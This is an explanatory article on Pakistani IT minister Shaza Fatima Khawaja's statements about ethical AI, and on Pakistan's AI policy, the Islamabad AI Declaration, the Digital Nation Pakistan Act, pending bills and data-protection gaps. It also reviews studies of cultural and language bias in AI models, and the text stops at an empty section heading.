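# Shaza Fatima Khawaja on AI Regulation, Ethics, Safeguards and Data Protection in Pakistan

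## Khawaja's office and Pakistan's rules on AI and data

Shaza Fatima Khawaja is the federal minister in charge of Pakistan's Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication (MoITT), which writes the federal government's policies on artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Pakistan has no statute on AI and no general law on personal data. It does have a cabinet policy on AI, a declaration of principles, a cybercrime law, a 2025 act that set up new digital bodies, and bills that parliament has yet to pass. Khawaja speaks often about ethical AI, safeguards and data protection. How binding her statements are depends on whether they rest on a law, a policy, a declaration or a pending bill.

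### The portfolio and its limits

Khawaja entered the cabinet on 11 March 2024 as a minister of state, the junior ministerial rank (Cabinet Division, 2024). She took charge of the IT portfolio the next day, according to *Ms. Shaza Fatima Khawaja Assumes Charge as Minister of State for IT* (2024), a release from PID, the government's press office. On 27 February 2025 she took the oath as a federal minister (Cabinet Division, 2025). The Cabinet Division's notice listed twelve new federal ministers without their portfolios. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif gave her information technology on 7 March, according to Yousafzai's *New ministers get portfolios, Pervez Khattak made PM’s aide on interior affairs* (2025). She still held the post in late November 2026.

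She was a university teacher and then a member of parliament before she became minister. According to *Shaza Fatima Khawaja*, a biography published by the mobile operators' association GSMA, she spent six years on the international relations and political science faculty of the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The biography also credits her with leading a plan to raise IT exports to 25 billion US dollars within five years, so the minister who speaks for safeguards is also responsible for the industry's growth.

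The Ministry of IT & Telecom's *Our Mandate* reproduces the ministry's entries from the Rules of Business of 1973, which divide federal work among the ministries. Under these entries, the ministry makes policy for the development of information technology, promotes the technology's applications, issues guidelines for standardising government software, and handles policy and legislation on telecommunications other than radio and television. Neither artificial intelligence nor personal data is listed, but the ministry has treated both as part of information technology.

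MoITT can draft and consult on its own authority, but other institutions make most of the decisions that follow. The federal cabinet approved the National AI Policy. Parliament passes statutes and can change the bills that ministers present. National Assembly amendments to the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill, which Khawaja had presented, replaced its clause on AI oversight. The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which runs the national identity system, issues digital identities under its own ordinance. The four provincial governments have a say in national digital plans through a commission that the prime minister chairs.

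### Policies, declarations, bills and acts

Khawaja's record contains four kinds of document, and their names can mislead. A policy is a plan the executive adopts for its own conduct. It can direct spending and set out what ministries must prepare, but a citizen ordinarily cannot sue a company for departing from it, and a company cannot be fined for ignoring it. A declaration is a public statement of principles, such as the Islamabad AI Declaration, which Khawaja presented in February 2026. It has practical effect only if officials write its principles into contracts, regulations or law.

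A bill is a proposed statute. It becomes an act, and binds the public, only after both houses of parliament pass it and the president assents. Any rules and regulations that a body makes under powers the act confers are also binding. The Senate's AI bill is easy to mistake for an act because its title is the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act, 2024, but parliament has never passed it.

An act can also make a policy binding. Section 27 of the Digital Nation Pakistan Act allows the federal government to issue policy directives to the Pakistan Digital Authority, which the act created to run the national digital plan, and the Authority must comply. Without such a provision, a policy depends on the government's willingness to carry it out.

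The main documents and speeches, in order of date, are these:

- **2023:** MoITT publishes a revised draft of the Personal Data Protection Bill.
- **September 2024:** The Senate receives the bill to regulate AI.
- **29 January 2025:** The president assents to the Digital Nation Pakistan Act.
- **23 July 2025:** Khawaja speaks in Islamabad on the AI policy, covered in ARY News' *Pakistan's AI policy formulated after consultations* (2025).
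- **July 2025:** The federal cabinet approves the National AI Policy.
- **February 2026:** Khawaja presents the Islamabad AI Declaration.
- **5 March 2026:** She answers National Assembly questions on digital rights, covered in APP's *Pakistan strengthens digital transformation & cybersecurity framework*.
- **June 2026:** The draft National Data Governance Policy appears, covered by Babar Khan (2026), in *Pakistan Digital Authority to oversee data governance under proposed national policy*.
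- **September 2026:** She addresses the LEAP technology event in Riyadh, covered in News Makers' *Pakistan Rapidly Building Robust Digital Ecosystem* (2026).
- **13 October 2026:** She speaks in Islamabad, covered in Radio Pakistan's *Shaza highlights progress on Digital Nation Pakistan agenda* (2026).
- **24 November 2026:** An address on cybersecurity appears in Dunya News' *Securing digital systems is government's top priority* (2026).

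### The law in December 2026

No Pakistani statute deals specifically with AI. The Senate's bill was still with the Standing Committee on Information Technology and Telecommunication in March 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). In November the law firm Morrison Foerster still listed Pakistan's AI legislation as pending.

General laws still cover some uses of AI. Parliament amended the cybercrime statute in 2025 to criminalise spreading information that a person knows or has reason to believe is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees, or both. The amendment does not mention AI, but Morrison Foerster notes that its offences cover AI-generated material that meets their elements. Someone who circulates a fabricated video can therefore face prosecution.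 The offence does not require the developer of the video tool to test it, document it or keep a person in charge of it.

Pakistan's constitution protects privacy, but in narrow terms. According to the text reproduced by UNHCR, Article 14(1) makes "the dignity of man" inviolable and, "subject to law", also "the privacy of home". It does not mention communications or data. Chambers treat the article as recognising a fundamental right to privacy in general. A columnist in Dawn, an English-language daily, goes further and counts privacy among the few constitutional rights free of "reasonable restrictions", while conceding that people have little shared understanding of what it means. The columnist's reading is hard to reconcile with the words "subject to law", which allow parliament to qualify the privacy of the home by statute.

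Article 8 of the *Constitution of Pakistan* voids laws that conflict with fundamental rights, including those in Article 14. A statute that authorised gross intrusions would therefore be open to challenge. But Article 14 sets no practical rules for a hospital, bank or ministry that holds personal records. Saifullah Khan (2026) argues in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* that citizens hand over identity, financial, health and location data every day, with no comprehensive law on how anyone may collect, use, share or keep it.

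The nearest substitute is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA), which DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Pakistan* describes. Section 16 makes it a crime to obtain, sell, possess, transmit or use another person's "identity information" without authorisation. A court can impose up to three years in prison, a fine of up to five million rupees, or both. The Act defines identity information as information that may identify or authenticate a person or information system and enable access to data or a system. That definition fits a national identity number or a password better than it fits the browsing records or inferred traits that a company might use to profile a customer.

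Enforcement usually starts with the victim, who can complain to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which investigates offences under PECA, or ask the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority to block, secure or destroy the information. PECA does not require organisations to report breaches, and Pakistan has no data protection regulator to receive such reports. Separate laws require banks, payment systems and credit bureaus to maintain confidentiality, and some sector rules require firms to report incidents.

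The practical weakness is that arrests come after the data has changed hands. Khan cites arrests that the NCCIA announced over the alleged sale of call records, SIM details, family registration information and location data. A data protection law would set rules in advance, requiring organisations to collect only the data they need, secure it and delete it when its purpose ends. Khan is arguing for such a law, but the enforcement record supports him. Chambers found no publicly reported administrative fine for a breach of individual privacy as of January 2026, and no dedicated privacy litigation.

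### The Digital Nation Pakistan Act

The *Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) is the only major digital statute, apart from the cybercrime amendment, that parliament has passed during Khawaja's tenure as IT minister. It took effect immediately and deals mainly with institutions. It creates a commission to set direction, an authority to carry out the work and a committee to review the authority.

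The top body is the National Digital Commission, which the prime minister chairs. Its other seventeen members include the four provincial chief ministers, seven federal ministers, the governor of the central bank and the heads of NADRA, the telecoms regulator, the tax board and the companies regulator. Khawaja has one seat. The Commission must meet at least every six months, and a quorum requires the prime minister and three-fourths of the membership. It approves the National Digital Masterplan, the overall plan for digitising the economy and government, and can issue directives to bodies that do not comply.

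The Pakistan Digital Authority sits beneath the Commission and has a chairperson and two other members. The prime minister appoints all three for a single five-year term and can remove them, but must record the reasons. The Authority drafts the Masterplan, sets standards and monitors compliance. If a public body ignores it, the Authority issues a notice and then refers the matter to the Commission. The act contains no schedule of offences or fines for private companies.

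The statute mentions artificial intelligence once, in section 8(g). The Authority carries out oversight, sets standards and enforces compliance "in areas assigned by the Commission", among them data governance, AI and virtual assets. The Commission therefore decides whether and how far the Authority oversees AI. The Authority must also avoid overlap with existing regulators. OECD's *Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA)* (2026) presents AI oversight as part of the Authority's mandate without mentioning that the Commission must assign it, and Morrison Foerster describe the Authority as the national body for AI regulation. The statute supports a more cautious description than either. The Authority's power over data is more direct, because section 8(h) requires it to develop and enforce a national data strategy across the public and private sectors, without prior assignment by the Commission.

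Khawaja has more influence over the Oversight Committee, which reviews the Authority's performance and finances for the Commission. As IT minister, she convenes it, and her ministry's top civil servant is its secretary. Digital Rights Foundation's *Senate Committee on Information Technology and Telecommunication approves Digital Nation Pakistan Bill* puts the word "impartial" in quotation marks when describing this arrangement. Opposition senators fought the bill in the Senate committee.

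In Dawn's *Digital Confusion Pakistan* (2025), a barrister who teaches competition law at the University of Manchester argues more broadly that the three bodies overlap, that government figures dominate them, and that neither the legislature nor the judiciary can hold them to account. She overstates her case when she describes the Oversight Committee as mainly ministry secretaries, since four of its nine members must be independent people from the private sector. However, those four serve at the prime minister's pleasure, which weakens their independence. Her complaint about the courts is well founded, because section 29 bars any court from hearing a challenge to decisions under the act. Given Article 8, it is uncertain whether that bar would survive a claim under Article 14. The Authority must publish an annual report and the Auditor-General's report on its accounts, but it sends its annual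 report to the Commission, the Committee and MoITT, and has no duty to lay it before either house of parliament.

Section 28 is the part of the act most relevant to data protection. Under it, the act overrides other laws, but any law that prescribes specific measures to protect citizens' data rights or cybersecurity prevails over the act. This exception would matter a good deal if parliament passed a general data protection statute. For now, it can apply only to PECA and the scattered sector rules.

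### The public record of her statements

Full transcripts of Khawaja's speeches are scarce. Much of the public record comes from the government's press office, state outlets such as APP and Radio Pakistan, and short news items that paraphrase her speeches. The Dunya News item of November 2026, a typical example, attributes to her the view that data protection and cybersecurity have become vital to national security. It is fair evidence of her theme, but it quotes no full sentence, so her exact wording is uncertain.

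Some reports also don't distinguish Khawaja's statements from her ministry's. The July 2025 ARY News article begins with remarks attributed to Khawaja, then states without attribution that Pakistan has no AI-specific regulatory structure. It then lists ministry policies in the style of an official brief. This passage may well reflect MoITT's position at the time, but nothing in the article shows that Khawaja said it.

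Nukta's *Pakistan approves Digital Nation Bill despite resistance from Khan's party* also contains small factual errors. It called Khawaja a federal minister when she was still a minister of state. It gave the Authority's chair up to two four-year terms and the Oversight Committee six members, but the gazetted act provides for one five-year term and nine members. Those figures probably came from the bill before it was amended.

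## What Khawaja means by ethical and safe AI

In February 2025, before her ministry had finished an AI policy, Khawaja joined a ministerial panel on ethical AI at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh. The Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, ran the panel. According to Dawn (2025), which worked from a news release, she called for strong regulatory frameworks, a global governance framework and governance models that prevent discrimination. She also asked for data privacy, security, transparency, accountability, equal access to digital opportunities and a smaller carbon footprint for AI. Dawn paraphrases her throughout and mentions no rule, enforcing body or deadline for any of these aims.

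Three months later, in *Superficial regulation*, the researcher and digital rights campaigner Shmyla Khan (2025) first criticized that vagueness. She wrote that Khawaja had not explained what an ethical framework would contain or mentioned the AI bill then before a Senate committee. Khan also objected to the timing, because the government had just passed the cybercrime amendments of 2025, which she said many people saw as a violation of human rights. It had also passed the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, which she faulted for lacking safeguards for data privacy and against exclusion. She suspected that talk of AI governance is often motivated by a wish to control the media.

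Khan wants developers and users of AI to work transparently, and people harmed by it to have a clear route to redress. She also wants regulators to look at facial recognition, predictive policing, welfare systems and the poorly paid workers, some of them in Pakistan, who label training data. She argues that most proposals regulate only what AI produces. Her description fits the cybercrime amendments, which place no duty on the makers of AI tools. The motive behind the amendments is harder to establish, and Khan herself credits the Senate committee and the ministry with caution in November 2024, when they advised that a dedicated AI regulator might be premature.

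### Five demands under one heading

"Ethical AI" in Khawaja's speeches covers at least five demands, and each would cost a government something different. Suppose a ministry used a model to rank applications for cash support:

- **Fairness:** Officials would have to compare the model's errors across groups, such as women and men, or speakers of Urdu and Balochi. They would first have to decide which groups matter and collect data on them.
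- **Transparency:** The ministry would have to tell applicants that a model took part and give reasons for a refusal.
- **Accountability:** A named official or body would have to answer for a wrongful refusal, and the applicant would need somewhere to appeal.
- **Human oversight:** An accountable person would need the time and authority to review a ranking, correct it or stop the system.
- **National testing capacity:** Pakistan would need trained evaluators, tests in its own languages and enough access to a foreign supplier's model to check the supplier's claims.

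A government can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, a ministry could publish a full account of a model that discriminates, or employ an official who approves every ranking without reading it. The later texts therefore answer Khan's objection only if they show who must do what, however often Khawaja has used the right words since Riyadh.

### The Islamabad AI Declaration

The most specific of those texts is the Islamabad AI Declaration, which Khawaja presented on 9 February 2026 at Indus AI Week, a government technology event. She said officials had finalised it after deliberations that included a roundtable with more than 40 technology leaders the night before, according to APP's *Shaza presents Islamabad AI declaration, outlining Pakistan’s global stance on AI* (2026). The prime minister approved it.

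APP lists eight "pillars", but the *Islamabad AI Declaration* (2026), as published by Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecommunication, has nine principles. APP's report omits the last, on international partnerships and AI diplomacy, and gives another as "explainable, auditable and safe AI". The published heading has "risk proportionate" instead of "safe", and the word "safety" appears nowhere in the document. Khawaja may have said "safe" on stage, or APP may have added the word.

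Two principles bear most directly on Khan's objection. The principle on human accountability allows AI to augment human capacity but not to replace lawful authority. It keeps "decisions of public consequence" under accountable human oversight, supported by review, due process and institutional responsibility. This goes well beyond the Riyadh remarks because it names things a citizen could ask for. But the Declaration does not define a decision of public consequence. The references to lawful authority and due process suggest decisions by the state, such as a tax assessment or the refusal of a benefit, though a bank's refusal of a loan might also qualify on a generous reading.

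The principle on explainable, auditable and risk-proportionate systems is narrower, because it covers only AI "deployed in government". It applies especially to systems that affect public rights or critical state functions. Officials must be able to explain such a system's results and open it to audit, and controls must be stricter where the risk is higher. The principle also requires data provenance, a record of where a system's data came from, and assurance mechanisms from the design stage. It places no duty on a private employer that screens job applicants with AI, or on the developer who sold the employer the software.

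The other principles do little to close that gap. One is coordinated oversight across federal and provincial systems. Another places national, state and citizen data under Pakistani law and includes a commitment to uphold privacy and dignity. It could apply to private holders of data if a statute gave it effect. The rest cover national purpose, proof of impact before expansion, skills, computing capacity and diplomacy. None mentions discrimination, the risk Khawaja had raised in Riyadh. The closest commitment is that AI should narrow social divides.

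*Pakistan’s AI Ambitions*, a commentary from the Islamabad policy institute SDPI, welcomes the Declaration's restraint and its preference for proven uses. It asks who would define "high risk", who would audit the models and who would conduct red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. It argues that human oversight requires trained auditors, technically literate ministries, independent review and clear liability law. It finds no plan for national testing laboratories or independent safety research, and calls the omission of explicit AI safety "notable".

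SDPI's questions expose a practical problem for an official who wants to apply the audit principle, because the Declaration sets no risk categories, names no auditor and provides no penalty for a ministry that ignores the principle. Declarations of principles do not usually include staffing plans, however, and the National AI Policy does assign oversight to named bodies. Khawaja had outlined an answer to Khan's question about content for government systems, but not for private ones. The Declaration also does not address Khan's complaint about the cybercrime amendments.

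### The argument at Geneva

Khawaja made her fullest argument about safety five months later, at the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance in Geneva. The UN General Assembly created the event to follow up on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform for governments and other interested parties to discuss cooperation and share good practice. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

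She spoke twice. At the plenary on 6 July she called for investment in infrastructure, talent, shared computing and open-source models so that developing countries could become equal partners. A release from Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecommunication (2026) states Pakistan's position that inclusion means "having a voice in writing the rules". It closes with a quotation, presumably hers, that includes the line "Without fairness, there is no trust." Here fairness means fairness between states. In Riyadh it had also meant that an AI system should not discriminate against people. A country could win an equal voice in Geneva and still run a biased welfare system at home, so progress on fairness between states is not evidence that people are treated fairly within them.

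The next day she addressed a session on safe and trustworthy AI, as APP reports in *AI systems must be developed, used in full compliance with international law*. She said safety is "not a purely technical matter", because language, culture and local realities shape it.

Research on Urdu gives this premise some support. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) adapted three English test sets on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty into 17,846 Urdu items. Native speakers replaced foreign names, laws and customs with Pakistani ones where needed, and corrected machine translations of the rest. On the 817 honesty questions, which invite common misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 88 per cent truthfully in English and 74 per cent in Urdu. Its combined score for truthful and informative answers was 70.2 in English and 50.6 in Urdu.

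Local content mattered as well as language. On the helpfulness test, a judge model compared each answer with a reference answer. The win rate of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, was 5.9 percentage points lower in Urdu than in English on items the team had only translated, and 14.1 points lower on items the team had adapted to Pakistan. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap widened much less, from 6.7 to 7.4 points. Only 335 of the 4,445 helpfulness items were adapted.

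The harmlessness figures look even worse, with a classifier marking 89 per cent of Urdu answers unsafe against 74 per cent of English ones. But it rated answers that were already in the dataset, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model would write for a Pakistani user. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may have smaller gaps. Even so, a good score in English is not sufficient evidence that a model will behave well in Urdu.

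Khawaja said that a small number of countries and technology firms increasingly shape the standards and benchmarks for safe AI, through national frameworks that exclude much of the developing world. Such standards risk being imposed on countries that had no part in making them. She concluded that states should make safety norms through inclusive processes under the UN, and technical standards in open standard-setting bodies.

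Khawaja also said that most of the ability to assess AI systems is in the countries that build them, and that developing countries should not have to rely on outside assurances they cannot check. She asked for shared evaluation tools, technical cooperation and regional partnerships.

The point about verification is the stronger of the two. A seat at the UN would not solve that problem, since Pakistan could help write a standard and still be unable to tell whether a model met it. Shared testing would be useful even if the UN agreed on nothing, but it would have to start with some testing capacity in Pakistan. SDPI's criticism of the Declaration applies here, because Khawaja was asking other governments to help build a capability for which her own statement of principles had set out no laboratory.

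Khawaja's position on interoperability, meaning national rules that fit together well enough for trade, research and data to cross borders, follows from her worry about imposed rules. She supported interoperable rules provided they serve as a bridge between systems and do not become a way for a few countries to impose their rules on others. For example, if many governments accepted the same safety certificate, a Pakistani firm that earned it could sell in all of those markets after one round of tests. But if three or four governments had written the certificate alone, the firm would in practice be following their law.

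In the same speech she called for "meaningful human oversight in both civilian and security domains" and for compliance with international law and the UN Charter. Her mention of security goes beyond the public services that the Declaration seems to cover. APP's report does not indicate whether she meant weapons, surveillance or intelligence work, or at what point a person would have to intervene. For weapons, oversight could mean that an officer approves each strike or that a commander approves a system once before it is used.

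### Genetic data and the control of advanced AI

Besides discrimination, Khawaja has warned about the misuse of genetic data. Speaking about genomics and precision medicine at a ceremony in Islamabad on 11 March 2026, she said that large-scale access to such data could allow hostile actors to develop viruses aimed at particular populations. Arab News' *Government says Pakistan preparing Cyber Security Act as digital expansion raises risks* (2026) paraphrases the warning and reports no evidence from her that anyone can yet make such a weapon. She treated the danger as one of data security and called for stronger cybersecurity, and she said the fact that digitisation carries risks "does not mean that we stop digitization".

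A news search for Khawaja's name with "loss of control" and "superintelligence" found no statement by her on losing control of advanced AI. The foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, did urge human control over AI in September 2026, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

### Foreign models and Pakistani culture

The risk she has described most vividly is cultural. On 11 November 2026, at the Margalla Dialogue, a policy conference in Islamabad, she asked, "Who is curating this reality for all of us?" Dunya News' *Foreign AI could threaten cultural, religious identity* (2026) reports her argument that ChatGPT and similar systems may reflect the societies that built them. She cited a comparison of their answers to the outlook of a young white man in California. She suggested that Pakistani children and young people were increasingly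 absorbing ideas from outside their own culture, with language and religion among the things at stake. Rulers had once changed societies by changing their schools, she said, but digital technology could now change societies directly.

The Express Tribune's *'AI must not deepen inequality'* (2026) gives a milder account of the same speech, in which she treats protecting identity, languages and culture as important alongside economic and national security. Both outlets also report her complaint that much of the developing world remains outside the main governance initiatives. At the same event she promised a data governance policy and a personal data law, and stressed human oversight as public services go digital.

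Her warning includes claims about what the models answer, why they answer that way, and how this affects young people. Researchers have tested the first claim most thoroughly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages and produced 840 answers. Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's World Values Survey responses.

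The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. For India, the only South Asian country in the study, the gap was 0.82. It was widest on women's careers after marriage, at 1.85 points, and almost as wide on arranged marriage. It was close to zero on a conflict between religion and career, which offers little support for the religious part of Khawaja's warning, though a single dilemma is too little evidence to settle the question. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), however, reviews earlier research that finds models converging on a Western, secular outlook.

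The study has other weaknesses. Pakistan was not in the sample. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, and the survey questions were sometimes a loose match, with opinion on divorce used as the benchmark for arranged marriage. For Japan, the models erred in the opposite direction, treating Japanese users as more group-minded than the survey shows them to be. This crude stereotyping of a foreign culture is also a fault, but a different one from a Californian outlook.

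*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 models' opinions on 62 political statements in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Most models came out economically left-wing and socially liberal, as Khawaja would expect. But two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and o1-mini, moved towards the authoritarian right in Urdu. A student may therefore get politically different answers in Urdu than in English. The statements come from a Western political quiz and, though adapted, may still fit Pakistani politics badly. The models are also now old.

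AI models' limited knowledge of Pakistan may be as much of a problem as foreign values. In *PakBBQ*, Hashmat, Mirza and Raza (2025) tested six models for social bias with 17,180 questions in English and Urdu. The models did worst on questions written specially for Pakistan, on topics such as sect, region and forms of address, with accuracy between 49 and 68 per cent. However, their bias scores ran mostly against the stereotypes. These results suggest that the models handle questions about Pakistani society poorly, but give little sign of bias against its minorities.

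The evidence is mixed for her explanation that models reflect the society that built them. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* cites a comparison of 19 models in which ideology varied with geopolitical origin. But in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested three small open models, from the United States, Poland and China, and found that none did best on its own country. They asked each model to answer survey questions as 63 kinds of people from those countries, then scored how far its distribution of answers was from the real one, with zero being a perfect match. The Chinese model's score for Chinese respondents, 0.436, was the worst in the study. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports that US values persist in Chinese models.

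None of these studies followed users to see whether their beliefs changed, so Khawaja's comparison with schooling remains a conjecture about the effect on young people. It is still reasonable to investigate in a country where about two-thirds of the population is young.

The doubt about origins also applies to the remedy Khawaja spoke of at Margalla, which was shared computing infrastructure to reduce dependence on foreign AI and wider access to open-source models. If Chinese developers can build a model that represents Chinese opinion badly, Pakistani ownership of the computers will not by itself produce one that represents Pakistanis well. Further training on local data can help, but it has side effects. When Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model on the five groups it had represented worst, its error for those groups fell by 16.8 per cent, but elderly Chinese replaced elderly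 Americans as the group with the worst errors. A Pakistani developer who corrected a model for Urdu speakers in Lahore would have to check how the correction had changed its answers for Baloch or Sindhi users, which requires the testing capacity Khawaja asked for in Geneva.

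## Regulation, adoption and the bodies meant to oversee AI

In early 2025, before it had finished its National AI Policy, Khawaja's ministry opposed an AI law on the grounds that Pakistan should build up its AI sector first and legislate later. The policy followed in July, with promises of human oversight, audits, a public register and several new bodies. Some of those promises depend on laws that parliament has not passed. Khawaja herself is to chair the council that reviews the policy's progress.

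### The case for waiting

MoITT gave its reasons in written comments on a Senate bill to regulate AI, which had reached the press by 2 January 2025. According to Business Recorder's *MoITT says it will be too early to regulate AI*, the ministry argued that:

- AI is emerging fast and has great potential, but Pakistan has yet to develop the ecosystem that a regulator would oversee.
- More than 50 countries have a national AI policy or strategy, while fewer than 10 have AI legislation.
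- Pakistan must first deal with data governance, data availability and data protection, because AI development depends on them.
- The government should therefore create an "enabling environment" through policy and introduce regulation afterwards.

Officials repeated the argument to the Senate's IT committee in May 2025. They added that early legislation could create bottlenecks for innovation and limit adoption, according to CW Pakistan's *Pakistan to Prioritize AI Ecosystem and National Policy Before Implementing AI Regulation* (2025). They said formal regulation would follow once the foundations were in place.

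The count of countries is the weakest part of this case. Most governments had not legislated, but that does not show they were right to wait, and many of them already had a data protection law. The point about data is stronger, because a duty to explain an AI decision is hard to enforce if nobody has a right to see the records behind it. But MoITT drafts the data protection bill, so it was asking senators to wait for a step partly within its own control. The reports give no date or test for deciding when the foundations would be ready.

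The ministry objected mainly to a new regulator, and a law need not create one. Parliament could, for example, ban the police from using a particular kind of facial recognition and leave enforcement to the existing courts.

None of these reports quotes Khawaja. Her officials stated the ministry's view that a law would come too early, though she is answerable for it. The written comments name her office and the planning minister's as the two leading AI policy, and add that both ministers had given special directions to involve the provinces. In July 2025, according to ARY News's paraphrase, she said that the government would now concentrate on carrying out the policy and that Pakistan had to embrace technology to progress.

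### The Senate's bill

Senator Afnan Ullah Khan of the ruling Pakistan Muslim League-N introduced the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill on 9 September 2024 as a private member's bill. It would have created a National Artificial Intelligence Commission in Islamabad. The News' *Senate bill seeks to regulate AI, proposes billion-rupee fines* lists the Commission's tasks, including keeping human oversight of AI in national security, health and education, making systems safe from malicious use, and giving all citizens fair access to AI. The government would have appointed the members, who could not have held public or political office while serving.

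The bill set fines of 1.5 billion to 2.5 billion rupees but did not specify which violations they applied to, so a small software firm could not have known what conduct might lead to a fine large enough to bankrupt it.

Digital rights campaigners also criticised the bill. Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation, told The News that it was "odd" and "abstract", since it dealt with the privacy of personal data in a country without a privacy law. MoITT's own argument about data was similar. Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy noted that the bill did not specifically address deepfakes, and thought Pakistan needed AI-friendly policies and research funding more than a law.

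Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, wanted to repair the bill. Its *Recommendations for Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence and Digital Nation Acts* (2025) took the form of a letter to Khawaja, dated 7 February 2025. It welcomed binding regulation and asked for much stricter terms:

- **Bans:** Parliament should prohibit public facial recognition, social scoring, predictive policing, emotion recognition and profiling tools that violate people's rights.
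- **Assessment:** Developers should look for human rights harms throughout a system's life. Anyone deploying a system should publish an impact assessment beforehand and reduce the risks it identifies.
- **Disclosure:** Public and private bodies should register systems that can affect people's rights in a public database.
- **Redress:** People should receive a meaningful explanation of AI-supported decisions and be able to complain free of charge. The bill allowed the Commission to charge fees for complaints.
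- **Independence:** Parliament should vet the Commission's members, and ties to AI companies should count as a conflict of interest.

Amnesty International had found a real defect in the Commission's independence. Under the bill, the federal government could have enlarged the Commission, prescribed its members' qualifications, changed how they were appointed and issued it policy directives. These powers would have made it hard for the Commission to restrain a government department. The letter also objected that the bill's eligibility rules risked excluding disabled people from membership.

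The ministry's position on binding law was already public, and its May briefing did not change that position. The Senate committee discussed the bill again on 31 July 2025, according to UrduPoint's *Senate IT Committee Reviews AI Regulation* (2025). The official record, the Senate of Pakistan's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2024* (2024), states that the committee neither passed nor rejected the bill, which therefore "stands withdrawn from the Committee", and lists the bill as "disposed of".

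The entry is undated, but the disposal probably came after March 2026, when Chambers still listed the bill as in committee. The Senate's record is better evidence of the bill's status than Morrison Foerster's "pending" label. In May 2025 officials expected regulation to come eventually through the proposed AI act, but someone would now have to introduce a new bill.

### The safeguards in the National AI Policy

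The policy met several of Amnesty's requests on paper. The third of six "pillars" in the *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), from Pakistan's Ministry of IT and Telecom, covers security and safeguards. If officials carried out this pillar in full, the ministry in the earlier example, which ranks applicants for cash support, would list its model in a public register, assess the model's impact and keep a person in charge of high-risk uses. Third-party auditors could examine how the model reached its decisions, and an applicant harmed by a bad ranking would have a way to seek redress.

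These audits and assessments are not confined to government systems, unlike the audit principle in the Islamabad AI Declaration. The policy also promises "a robust legal framework with clear penalties for non-compliance", which would require the kind of legislation that MoITT had called premature. The policy does not define "high-risk" or "high-impact", so an official could avoid an assessment by deciding that a system was neither.

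The privacy clause is mostly about computer security. It provides for multi-factor authentication, role-based access and regular reviews of who has access. These measures would help keep thieves and unauthorised staff out of a database, but they do not limit what a ministry collects. One of the pillar's progress indicators also calls for a mechanism to synchronise the systems of NADRA, the tax board, hospitals, schools and ministries through real-time data sharing. That could make services faster, but it would also make a single breach or misuse more damaging.

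A proposed AI Directorate would issue regulatory guidelines on disinformation, privacy breaches and "fake news" involving generative AI. It would also promote licensed training data and credit for creators, to limit copyright infringement.

The policy also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. A lender, for example, might try a credit-scoring model on a limited number of customers while the regulator watched for unfair refusals and worked out which rules should apply. The policy gives two targets for 2027, 20 participating enterprises in one chapter and 50 in another. It does not specify who would compensate a customer harmed during a trial.

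### The proposed oversight bodies

The policy refers to an ethics board, a directorate, a council and an implementation cell, but describes them in very different detail.

| Body | Members | Powers | Deadline | Independence from MoITT | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics board | None listed | None listed | None | Described as independent, without detail | Unconfirmed |
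| AI Directorate | None listed | Guidelines on generative AI; governance frameworks; help with adoption | 2026 | Under a planned data protection commission | Parent commission does not exist |
| AI Council | IT minister as chair; senior federal and provincial officials; outside experts; sector representatives | Reviews progress; guides AI Fund spending; issues ethics guidelines | None | Chaired by Khawaja | Unconfirmed |
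| Policy Implementation Cell | None listed | Daily implementation; support for the Council | None | Inside MoITT | Unconfirmed |

The ethics board is absent from the chapter on implementation and appears only in one sentence of the pillar on public awareness, as an example of an independent body that could build trust.

The AI Directorate is the closest thing to a regulator. It is meant to sit under the National Commission for Personal Data Protection, which cannot be created until the Personal Data Protection Bill passes. Until then, the Directorate cannot exist in the form the policy describes, and its 2026 deadline is weeks away. Under the policy, it would both write rules for AI and "streamline AI adoption" in the public and private sectors.

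The Council and the Cell do not depend on that bill. MoITT could have formed the Cell by an internal order at any time since July 2025, but neither body is confirmed to exist. Khawaja would sit on the Council with her ministry's top civil servant, its member for digital and emerging technology, two other federal secretaries, the provincial chief secretaries, and the heads of the Higher Education Commission and the Pakistan Digital Authority. Academia, industry, civil society and citizen advocacy groups would each have one expert. The Cell would report to the same ministry member who sits on the Council, so if the public register were late, the people reviewing the delay would include those responsible for it.

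### Training, money and jobs

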